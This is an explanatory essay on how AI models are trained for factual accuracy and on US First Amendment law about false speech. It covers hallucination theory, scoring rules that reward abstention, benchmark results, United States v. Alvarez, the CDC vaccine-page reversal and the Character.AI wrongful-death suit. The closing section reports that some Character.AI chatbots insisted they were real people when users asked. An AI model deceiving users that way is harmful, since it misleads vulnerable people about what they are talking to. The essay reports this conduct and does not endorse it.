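# Factuality training for AI models and the First Amendment's protection of false speech

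## How models are trained to be accurate, and why that raises a free-speech question

Factuality training makes an AI model's factual statements correct more often, as measured against some reference for what is true. Companies that develop large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do this training because their models hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact without their developers intending it. Governments in the US increasingly ask for accurate models, pay for them, or threaten penalties over inaccurate ones.

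That interest raises a question under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 that this protection has no general exception for false statements, in *United States v. Alvarez*, a case about a man who lied about holding a military medal. So officials who press a developer to eliminate false answers may be engaged in truth-based suppression, which means removing, penalising or discouraging expression because they consider it false. Whether they are depends a good deal on how the training works and who decides which answers count as true.

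### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text (encyclopedias, news, books, forum posts, scientific papers) and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the text that actually appears. They minimise the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a piece of training text x. The resulting model, called a base model, is good at continuing a passage plausibly. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if a misconception is common in the training text, a base model scores better by reproducing it.

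Bad source material is only part of the trouble. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proved that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every training document were correct. Their argument compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The sorter will make some mistakes, and the model's own error rate when it generates text then has a floor:

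error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistakes) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − (miscalibration)

The two subtracted terms are usually small. The middle term is tiny for a question like a person's birthday, which has one true answer and 364 false ones. The other term, miscalibration, is the gap between the probabilities a model assigns and how often those outcomes occur. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, and tests on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 found it well calibrated.

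A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model can tell true birthdays from false ones only if its training text contained them, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues showed that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

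Hallucination is still avoidable. As the same paper points out, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language. The proof shows that correct source text is not enough to prevent hallucination, and that someone has to do further work on the model afterwards.

That work happens in the second stage, post-training. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on examples of good conversations. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model, or a simple program with an answer key. Post-training reduces some kinds of error, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions that the base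 model picked up from its training data.

Where a model's accuracy comes from matters for the law. In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen attacks a draft policy on AI accuracy from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The firm argues that a model has no natural state of neutral truth for a developer to interfere with. ZwillGen was writing as a critic of regulation, but the technical literature supports it on this point. A base model reflects the text it was trained on, errors included, and its reliability comes from deliberate choices made later.

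### Rewarding right answers and "I don't know"

Factuality training applies the reinforcement loop to questions that someone can check. A typical version goes like this:

1. The developer collects questions, each with a reference answer or a set of documents that contain it.
2. The model generates several answers to each question.
3. A grader compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct, wrong, or an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer or said that it did not know.
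4. The developer's scoring rule turns each mark into a reward.
5. The algorithm raises the probability of answers that earned more than the average for that question and lowers the rest, and the loop starts again.

Most of the interest lies in the fourth step. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs c points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)c points for giving it. Abstaining brings nothing either way. So answering pays only when

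p − (1 − p)c > 0, which is the same as p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 0 the threshold is zero, and guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. With c = 3 the threshold is 3/4, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If it has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% the expected score is +0.2, so it should answer.

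The algorithm does not need a separate report of the model's confidence to produce this behaviour. Say the model answers a hard question four times, once correctly, twice wrongly and once with "I don't know". With c = 3, the rewards are 1, −3, −3 and 0, which average −1.25. The abstention scores above that average, so training makes it more common. With c = 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the abstention scores below average and training discourages it as much as a wrong answer.

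Kalai and colleagues think the field has mostly been training and testing at c = 0, with no penalty for wrong answers. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right. The guesser wins 70 to 60 on an ordinary leaderboard. If each error loses 3 points, the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the model that abstained still scores 60.

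They propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing tests, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They admit that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary. An ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, which differs between a trivia question and a drug dose, but they consider that impractical. How much a finished model guesses is therefore partly a policy decision. ZwillGen similarly points out that users want both answers and accuracy, and that past some point a developer can give them more of one only by giving them less of the other.

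### How often current models guess

Test results from 2026 show how far apart developers are on that trade-off. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a benchmark of factual recall called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dated October 2026. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by the total of its wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. In the example above, the model that guessed on everything would have a rate of 100% and the model that abstained would have a rate of 0%, though their factual knowledge is nearly the same.

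In the benchmark's results from late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%. A small model cannot store many facts, so its low rate reflects its readiness to abstain much more than its knowledge.

The most accurate model on the same test was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly at maximum effort, though a different model was the least likely to make things up. Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest net score, 67, on a scale that rewards correct answers, penalises errors and ignores abstentions. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the firm's description, then the model was wrong on about 12% of questions and had a hallucination rate of a little over half.

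Hallucination rates can also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. (Those figures predate the October revision of the question set, so they are not directly comparable with the ones above.) Because accuracy changed so little, the drop suggests that the newer model abstains far more often when it would otherwise be wrong. Hallucination does not look like a fixed limit of the technology, since one developer nearly halved the rate between two releases.

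### Factuality and honesty

Honesty training instead aims to make a model output what it internally treats as true and express uncertainty, whether or not the model is correct. The idea makes sense because researchers can detect some of this inside a model. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found signals in a model's internal activations about whether a statement is accurate and how uncertain the model is. Honesty training is meant to make the output match those signals.

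Factuality and honesty are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. If nearly all of a model's training text repeated the same mistake, the model could repeat it too and still be honest. A developer could also train a model to give a correct answer that conflicts with its internal signals, which would improve its factuality score but make it less honest. Rewarding abstention promotes both properties, which is probably why people tend to confuse them.

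The distinction between honesty and factuality matters legally because if the government requires a model to be factual, someone has to decide what is true. An honesty requirement only concerns whether the model's output matches its own internal representations.

### Who picks the reference

Developers can train a model to be accurate with general methods or with a list of approved answers. General methods include the penalty for errors described above, training for calibration, and training the model to find and cite sources. They apply to any subject and don't dictate the model's answer on a particular one. With a list, the developer writes down questions and the answers it wants, then trains the model until it gives them. This is quick and works well on the listed questions, but if a government supplies the list, it is also the method that looks most like an official orthodoxy.

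The difference is smaller than it first appears, because the general methods also need a reference. Someone has to grade a model's answers to learn whether those it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. A model that cites sources needs a rule about which sources count. Artificial Analysis used a language model to write the 6,000 questions in the first version of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, from academic and industry sources that the company judged authoritative. Even *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical study of hallucination, relies on a reference. It has no independent notion of truth and defines a fact as whatever the chosen collection of documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

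Consistency checks come closest to avoiding the need for an answer key. A developer can ask a model the same question in several ways and treat conflicting answers as a warning sign. But a model can be consistently wrong, and checking for that requires an answer key. Honesty training has the same limitation, since researchers usually learn to read a model's internal signals by feeding it statements they have already labelled true or false.

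For most questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, the choice of reference is uncontroversial. There are also questions that no answer key could settle. When ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century, all three put Franklin Roosevelt first but then diverged. The difficult cases for the law lie in between, where a question has a factual answer supported by strong evidence but people in power dispute it.

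### The vaccine example

Suppose a government wants AI models to give a particular answer to a question of this kind, such as whether vaccines cause autism. It might pass a law, put a clause in a contract, call an executive or threaten an investigation. American law treats these methods differently even when the desired answer is the same.

The scientific evidence weighs heavily against a link between childhood vaccines and autism. In NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and concludes that there is no link. The obvious official reference was *Autism and Vaccines*, a web page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. For years,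 its first key point was that studies had shown no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism.

In November 2025 the CDC reversed that message. CNN's Asuka Koda reported that the agency acted at the direction of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines. The CDC page's first key point is now that the old assurance is not based on evidence, because researchers have "not ruled out" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. The second is that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. Scientists interviewed for Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* called the change anti-science and potentially harmful.

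The revised page shifts the standard of proof. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, it acknowledges that federal reviews found strong evidence of no association, then argues that the underlying studies are flawed. For several other infant vaccines, it cites reviews that found too little evidence to accept or reject a causal link. But no set of studies can exclude every possible effect, so failing to rule out a link is not evidence that one exists. In August 2026, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

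The agency defended the edit as a matter of accuracy, citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It also left the old header, "Vaccines do not cause autism", above the new text, with an asterisk and a footnote attributing this to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. In July 2026 the agency altered its autism statement again. Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that Senator Bill Cassidy would now back the nominee to run the agency, although the updated website still described the claim as not evidence-based.

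Suppose a developer had promised to train its model to match "official health information" and used that page as the answer key, with c = 3. In October 2025, the answer "studies show no link" would have earned 1 point, and "studies have not ruled it out" would have lost 3. A month later the scores would have been swapped, though the algorithm, the penalty and the scientific evidence had not changed. The developer would have reversed its model's answer because a cabinet secretary ordered a web page rewritten.

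### What the First Amendment restricts

The First Amendment restricts only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. A developer that trains its own model without government prompting is a private party, so it may use the pediatricians' statement, the CDC's page, or neither as its reference. Users who dislike the result have no First Amendment claim against the company. The Supreme Court reads this requirement strictly. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it held that a private nonprofit running public-access television channels in New York was not a state actor, even though the city had chosen it to run them. Private conduct can become state action when the government compels it or takes part in it. Officials who informally press a private company to change the speech it carries or produces, a practice called jawboning, also violate the First Amendment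 themselves if the pressure amounts to coercion.

The CDC's edit was plainly the act of a government body, but it did not violate anyone's freedom of speech. Government may express views of its own, including bad ones, and it may change them. The constitutional question starts when officials try to make someone else's model repeat them. (It also assumes that a model's answers count as protected speech at all, which courts have not settled.)

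Judges then consider what kind of rule they are reviewing. A content-based rule, such as a law barring chatbots from discussing vaccines, applies to speech because of its subject or message. Viewpoint discrimination is a content-based rule that favours one side of a dispute, and courts distrust it most. A law that let chatbots deny a link between vaccines and autism but not assert one would be viewpoint discrimination, and so would a law that let them assert the link but not deny it. The first law would still be classified this way even though the evidence supports the side it favours, but that evidence could matter when the government tries to justify the law.

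How a rule is classified determines how hard it is for the government to defend. Content-based rules normally face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, because the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this test even to a town's sign code, because the code set different limits for political signs and signs giving directions to events. Rules that restrict speech without regard to its content, such as noise limits, get intermediate scrutiny, under which the interest must be important and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary. Rules that don't restrict speech at all need only a rational basis, which nearly every law has.

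Speech that proposes a transaction, such as advertising, is called commercial speech and has weaker protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a state may ban commercial speech that is misleading, and may restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A developer that advertised a 4% hallucination rate when its tests showed 50% would probably get little protection from the First Amendment. That does not make every answer the model gives a customer commercial speech. An answer about autism, for example, proposes no sale, even if the customer pays a subscription to get it.

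Government can also violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, which means ordering a private party to make or carry it. In the classic case, *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that schools could not force children to salute the flag. An order that every chatbot must give the government's answer on vaccines would raise the same objection. Businesses get less protection when the order concerns facts about what they sell. Since *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, courts have let governments require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial settings, if the disclosures reasonably serve an aim such as preventing deception and are not unduly burdensome. A requirement to disclose a chatbot's tested error rate might qualify. A required statement about vaccines and autism would be harder to justify, because a claim can be factual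 and well supported but still controversial.

The First Amendment also limits the conditions that government can attach to its funding. A condition is unconstitutional if it requires recipients to give up a constitutional right outside the funded activity in exchange for a benefit. An agency that buys a chatbot for its clinics has wide freedom to specify what the chatbot tells patients, but much less freedom to require the seller to give everyone else the same answer.

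Under this scheme, government measures built on general methods would seem the safest, but enforcing them could still require the government to choose between viewpoints. A rule that every model must lose three points for an error and none for an abstention doesn't single out a subject or viewpoint. To enforce it, though, an agency would have to decide which answers were errors. On vaccines and autism, it would have to choose between the pediatricians' reading of the evidence and the one on the CDC's page.

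## The stolen valor case: when the law protects false statements

Xavier Alvarez lied often, telling people that he had played hockey for the Detroit Red Wings and had once married a Mexican starlet. In 2007, at his first public meeting as a board member of a water district in Claremont, California, he introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest US military award for valor. As SCOTUSblog noted, he had never served in the military.

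The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a federal crime to falsely claim a military decoration. The penalty was up to six months in prison, or a year if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. The Act applied even if the speaker gained nothing from the lie, and Alvarez apparently gained nothing from his. The ABA Journal pointed out that the text did not mention intent, so it seemed to cover a veteran who confused one medal with another. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to argue on appeal that the Act violated the First Amendment.

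In June 2012 the Supreme Court ruled for Alvarez by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez*, but the six did not agree on why. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of them. His opinion is called a plurality because it had the most votes on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, reached the same result using a less strict test. Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas.

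### The three opinions

The government argued that false statements have no value in themselves and that the Constitution protects them only where punishing them would deter people from saying true things. It could cite the Court's own words, including a line from *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that "there is no constitutional value in false statements of fact".

Kennedy (2012), in *United States v. Alvarez*, replied that all such lines came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other harm that the law already recognised. The Court had never faced a statute that targeted "falsity and nothing more". Government may restrict speech for its content only within a few historic categories, such as incitement, defamation and fraud, and Kennedy found no general exception for falsehood among them. He also feared that if Congress could punish this lie, told in any setting and for no gain, it could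 list other subjects on which lying is a crime, and he saw no principle that would limit the list.

Kennedy then applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that the government had a compelling interest in the integrity of military medals, but said it had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's made the public think less of the medals. Counter-speech, which means answering false speech with true speech, was also a less restrictive remedy. People in Claremont thought Alvarez was a phony before the FBI began investigating him. Once the lie became public, people ridiculed him online and a fellow board member called for his resignation. Kennedy added that the government could publish a database of medal recipients, which would make such lies easy to expose.

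In his concurrence, reproduced on FindLaw, Breyer weighed the Act's harm to speech against the importance of its aim and asked whether a narrower law could achieve much the same thing. He called this intermediate scrutiny and thought it suitable for false statements about "easily verifiable facts", which contribute less to public debate than true ones. He thought such statements still deserve some protection, because a lie can comfort the sick or stop a panic, and fear of prosecution can silence people who are telling the truth. Prosecutors could also apply the law selectively, for example by charging a pacifist who falsely claims to be a war hero while ignoring liars on their own side. He concluded that the Act failed because Congress could have limited it to lies that cause specific harm, or to settings where harm is likely.

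Alito thought the Act was already narrow enough. As the justices read it, the Act covered only people who knowingly lied about plain facts of their own lives. When the Court asked what truthful speech the Act might deter, Alvarez's lawyer conceded that there was none. Alito also cited evidence that the lies were common. Of 49 people who identified themselves as Medal of Honor recipients in a Library of Congress oral history project, 24 had not received it. Those figures undercut Kennedy's confidence that liars get caught, though they don't show that the public had come to value the medal less.

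The Pentagon opened a public website of valor awards less than a month after the ruling. In 2013 Congress passed a new Stolen Valor Act. According to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, the act covers lies told to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

### Which opinion controls

Lower courts have had trouble identifying the rule the case established. When no five justices share a rationale, *Marks v. United States* (1977) requires judges to follow the narrowest ground that supports the result. Breyer's ground looks narrower because his test would strike down fewer laws, but it is also broader in that he gave every false statement some protection, while Kennedy put fraud and similar lies outside the First Amendment.

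Colloton (2021), writing for the federal appeals court in St. Louis in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds*, concluded that neither Kennedy's opinion nor Breyer's is a narrower version of the other, so only the result binds. Judge Gruender, on the same panel, would have followed Kennedy, partly because Kennedy's approach changed existing law the least. The appeals court for the western states avoided choosing between the two opinions in *United States v. Elven Swisher*, a case about a man who wore medals he had not earned. Ikuta (2016) found there that the ban on wearing such medals failed both opinions' tests. The dissenters in that case treated Breyer's opinion as controlling, as did a commentator in the Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review, who regretted that it was.

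The choice matters because a carefully drafted law against false statements might pass Breyer's test but fail Kennedy's. Recent decisions favour Kennedy's. In *Rodríguez-Cotto v. González-Colón* (August 2026), the First Circuit struck down a Puerto Rico law that made it a crime to spread a knowingly false alarm about an imminent catastrophe during a declared emergency. The law required both knowledge that the alarm was false and danger to life, health or property, so it was much narrower than the Stolen Valor Act. The court noted that the Supreme Court has generally not adopted Breyer's milder approach to content-based laws. It added that his test would not have applied anyway, because claims about how well masks work, or how much damage an approaching storm will do, are not easy to verify.

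In the same decision, the court reasoned that a law is content-based if an official has to judge whether a statement was true in order to decide whether the speaker broke the law. By that reasoning, a ban on false answers by chatbots would be content-based even if it covered every subject equally and favoured no viewpoint.

### Lies that the law still punishes

None of the justices doubted that government may punish many kinds of lie. Breyer went through the main ones to show how much narrower they are than the Stolen Valor Act:

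| Kind of falsehood | Harm | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Damage to a person's reputation | The speaker knew that the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, if the target is a public figure. For a private person, carelessness can be enough |
| Fraud | Loss to a victim who relied on the lie | The lie was knowing or reckless, and material |
| Perjury | Corruption of a court's judgment | The speaker lied under oath, deliberately, about something material |
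| False statements to federal officials | Interference with the work of government | The lie was knowing, willful and material |
| Impersonating an official | Loss of trust in government, or people tricked into obeying an impostor | The speaker pretended to hold office, and often deceived someone into acting |

A lie is material if it could influence the decision it concerns. Each of these laws protects someone or something specific, and nearly all require a culpable state of mind. That requirement is meant to protect honest speakers, who would otherwise have to worry about every mistake. The Court had held that even in defamation cases, only a knowing or reckless falsehood may lead to punishment. Kennedy accused the government of using that limit to justify punishing knowing falsehoods everywhere.

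Commercial law puts less weight on the speaker's state of mind. A company can infringe a trademark unintentionally if customers are likely to be confused. Tushnet (2012), in *U.S. v. Alvarez*, noted that Kennedy tied false commercial speech to fraud, although modern advertising law reaches well beyond deliberate fraud. A developer that innocently overstated its model's accuracy in an advertisement could still be liable.

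Colloton's Eighth Circuit decision shows how courts apply the harm requirement. Iowa had made it a crime to enter a farm facility by false pretences, or to lie in a job application there while planning to do something the owner had not authorised. The law targeted activists who go undercover to film the treatment of animals. The court upheld the ban on entry by false pretences, because trespass is a harm that the law has recognised for centuries. It struck down the ban on lying to get a job, because it covered lies that could not affect the hiring decision, such as exaggerating an exercise routine or claiming to like the interviewer's tie.

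Gruender worried that if a legislature could create a legally recognised harm by statute, it could remove protection from any falsehood by declaring it an injury. He would therefore count only the kinds of injury that people could sue over in 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment. On his view, Congress could not get around *Alvarez* by giving users a right not to receive inaccurate answers. He also pointed out that government may not discriminate by viewpoint even among lies it may punish. So a legislature may outlaw fraud by people selling medical products, but it may not outlaw only the frauds that disparage vaccines.

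### Facts, opinions and contested science

Only a statement of fact can be false in the sense these laws require. In *Gertz*, a case about a magazine that had called a Chicago lawyer a communist, the Court wrote that there is no such thing as a false idea. It said that society relies on other ideas, not on judges and juries, to correct a bad opinion. Almost immediately afterward, it wrote that false statements of fact have no constitutional value.

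*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) made the boundary more exact. A newspaper columnist had suggested that a high school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Court refused to create a separate exemption for opinion, since a writer could then escape liability just by putting "I think" before an accusation. It asked whether a reasonable reader would take the statement as a factual claim and whether someone could prove it false. Saying that the coach lied under oath meets both conditions, but calling him a disgrace does not.

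Some AI output is easy to sort this way. A wrong birthday is a false statement of fact, while a chatbot's list of the most influential Americans is an opinion. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that filed comments with the FTC in 2026, argues that chatbot answers deserve no less protection than Google's search results. It cites a court that treated those results as opinions about which websites matter. The comparison works for a list of recommendations, but less well for a sentence such as "this drug is safe at 500 milligrams", which a reader will take as a fact.

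Contested scientific claims are harder to classify. "Vaccines cause autism" passes the *Milkovich* test for a factual claim because researchers can gather evidence against it. But scientific statements usually include some judgment about the strength of the evidence. The CDC's current wording, that studies have "not ruled out" a link, is hard to call literally false, but it misleads readers.

In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York treated some scientific conclusions much like opinions. A drug company had sued over a journal article that favoured a rival's treatment for premature infants. The court held that an article's conclusions on a question scientists still dispute cannot support a claim of false advertising if its authors describe their data and methods accurately. Judges applying this rule must decide whether scientists still dispute the question.

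Historical and scientific claims also have protection that doesn't depend on calling them opinions. Alito wrote that laws against false statements about history, science and similar matters would create an unacceptable danger of suppressing the truth. He accepted that these subjects have true answers, but thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". Breyer agreed that such laws call for strict scrutiny in many contexts, and Kennedy would have applied it to them in any case. All nine justices were therefore wary of letting the government punish error on contested public questions, though they split over punishing a lie that anyone could check against a list of medal recipients.

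The Court reasoned similarly in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026. Colorado had banned counsellors from using talk therapy to try to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The justices found, by eight votes to one, that the ban discriminated by viewpoint, and they sent the case back for strict scrutiny, SCOTUSblog reported. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning that deference to "prevailing professional views may not always end well", and notes that Kagan would have found the case closer if the law had been neutral between viewpoints. Gorsuch's warning would also apply to a statute requiring chatbots to follow the medical consensus on vaccines, even if that consensus is well founded.

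### Scholars on regulating falsehood

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, thinks the law has become too protective of false statements. In *Liars* (2021), he argues that government should be able to regulate a falsehood if it can show that the statement threatens serious harm and that no approach more protective of speech would prevent it. He would weigh the speaker's state of mind and the size, likelihood and timing of the harm, so a deliberate lie that will soon injure people would get the least protection. His best argument is that people tend to believe what they hear, falsehoods can spread faster than corrections, and an impression can survive after the claim behind it is refuted. If that is right, counter-speech is a less reliable remedy than Kennedy believed.

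The usual reply is that officials have the same weaknesses and more power. Sunstein would make the government prove its case in court. That helps, but courts rely on expert agencies for facts, and those agencies can be badly wrong, as the CDC's reversal on vaccines and autism shows.

Helen Norton of the University of Colorado takes a middle position. Her *Lies and the Constitution* (2012) focuses on whom a lie harms. A lie may injure the listener it deceives or a third party, such as a person it defames, and these injuries give government a stronger reason to act than dislike of lying does. Her approach explains most of the table above. It works less well for harms spread thinly over many people, such as a gradual loss of trust in vaccines or elections, where no single lie does much damage. Norton has also written about lies told by government itself, which the Constitution restrains only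 in limited circumstances, so a citizen misled by an official web page usually has to rely on voters and journalists for a remedy.

On the other side, Jeff Kosseff argues in *Liar in a Crowded Theater* (2023) that the benefits of broad protection for falsehood outweigh its harms. Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* draws on his book to recount how courts applying *Alvarez* struck down laws against campaign lies in Ohio, Minnesota and Massachusetts. Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI* reviews state laws on false AI-made images and recordings of candidates and finds that most of the provisions face serious First Amendment hurdles. It favors digital watermarks and labels instead. An election deepfake ruling covered by The Volokh Conspiracy in January 2026 has since relied on *Alvarez*, and the consent decree in *Missouri v. Biden*, a case about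 federal pressure on social media companies, quotes it.

Defenders of broad protection are most persuasive about enforcement, because whoever holds office would control any power to punish political lies, and existing law already covers many of the worst private harms. They are less persuasive when they assume that a correction will reach the people who heard the lie. It did in Claremont, where Alvarez spoke at a public meeting and reporters wrote about him.

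### A falsehood without a liar

*Alvarez* concerned a man who faced prison for a statement he knew was false. When a model produces a made-up birthday, no one has decided to deceive anyone. The developer didn't write the sentence and usually wouldn't want the model to produce it.

A model's accidental errors may have a weaker claim to protection than Alvarez's lie. Alvarez had a personal interest, however foolish, in how he presented himself, but a model's developer has no comparable interest in a wrong date. Breyer's reasons for tolerating lies, such as kindness or privacy, don't explain why anyone should value an accidental error. On Alito's view, a false statement with no value of its own deserves protection only if punishing it would also deter valuable speech.

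Punishing hallucinations would probably suppress true statements as well as false ones, and the arithmetic of factuality training shows how. Take 100 questions on which a well-calibrated model is 80% sure of its answers. If errors carry no penalty, it answers them all and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. If a fine makes the penalty for an error nine times the reward for a correct answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, so it answers none of them. The fine would prevent 20 false statements, but also 80 true ones. Courts call this chilling, and they normally have to guess at its size. A developer could reduce the loss by training the model to express its doubts when it answers, but only if the law treated "probably 1962, though I'm not sure" more leniently than an error stated without doubt.

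The lack of intent also makes hallucinations hard to fit into the traditional exceptions. Most of the laws in the table punish people who knew they were speaking falsely or ignored an obvious risk that they were. A rule that punished innocent errors would be harsher in that respect than the Stolen Valor Act, which the justices interpreted to cover only deliberate lies. The government might answer that developers are reckless, because they know from testing how often their models guess. But a general error rate doesn't tell a developer which statements are wrong, and in cases about public figures courts ask whether the publisher doubted the particular statement. Defamation suits over AI output raise this problem. The answer could change if developers learn to read a model's internal signals reliably, because a company that saw that its model's signals marked a claim as false, and let the claim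 through anyway, would look much more like a knowing liar.

Counter-speech also works differently for chatbots because most conversations with them are private. Nobody else is there to object, and a user who asks about an obscure subject may never discover the mistake. ICLE relies on competition instead, pointing out that Google quickly revised its chatbot after the public criticised ideologically charged false output. Public embarrassment works when many people see a conspicuous error, but it does much less when a chatbot tells one person at home a plausible but wrong dose. A developer can, though, correct an error for every user at once, which nobody could do with a rumour. Government can also help by publishing reliable data, much as Kennedy suggested for medals.

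The choice between Kennedy's test and Breyer's would also matter most for errors about drug doses. Suppose Congress banned developers from knowingly leaving a reported error about a drug's maximum safe dose uncorrected, if the error was likely to injure patients. Breyer's test would probably allow the law, because the fact is usually easy to check, the harm is physical and the developer knows about the error. Under Kennedy's test, the government would have to either show that the speech fits a historic category of unprotected speech or prove that warnings, published data and ordinary lawsuits could not prevent the harm.

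Users may also have a claim, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in *Siri-ously?* (2016) that protection for AI output could rest largely on its value to listeners and on the need to restrain government, even if the machine has no rights. Listeners who want accurate answers have little reason to defend a hallucinated birthday, but they have a strong reason to object if a rule against hallucinations also deprives them of answers that are probably true.

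## The Character.AI lawsuit: whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

*Alvarez* protects a false statement only if it counts as speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, Florida, declined to say that a chatbot's output is speech. Her case concerned a boy's death, but the question she left open determines how much of the law on false speech applies to AI models.

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities, fictional people and therapists. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app and withdrew from the life around him. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. That October, Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies,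 along with its founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case page from her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

Garcia argued that the app was a defective product and that it deceived its users, since many characters insisted they were real people when asked. The company replied that the First Amendment barred all of her claims. Defendants can raise that defence even when a private person sues them, because a court that orders them to pay damages is part of the government.

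### What the judge decided

Conway's 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, first let the company rely on its users' rights. People normally can't assert someone else's rights in court, but judges make exceptions for sellers. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. The order calls the users' right to receive the chatbots' speech "purported", since it exists only if the output is speech. A news report on the Free Speech Center's website said, less cautiously, that Conway had found that users have this right.

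To argue that its chatbot's output was speech, Character.AI compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway wanted to know how a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) resembled them, for instance in communicating ideas. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." At that stage of the case, she was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

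The judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also let the deception claim proceed. That claim is the part of the case closest to an accuracy rule, because under it a chatbot's false statement that it is human would be an unlawful trade practice.

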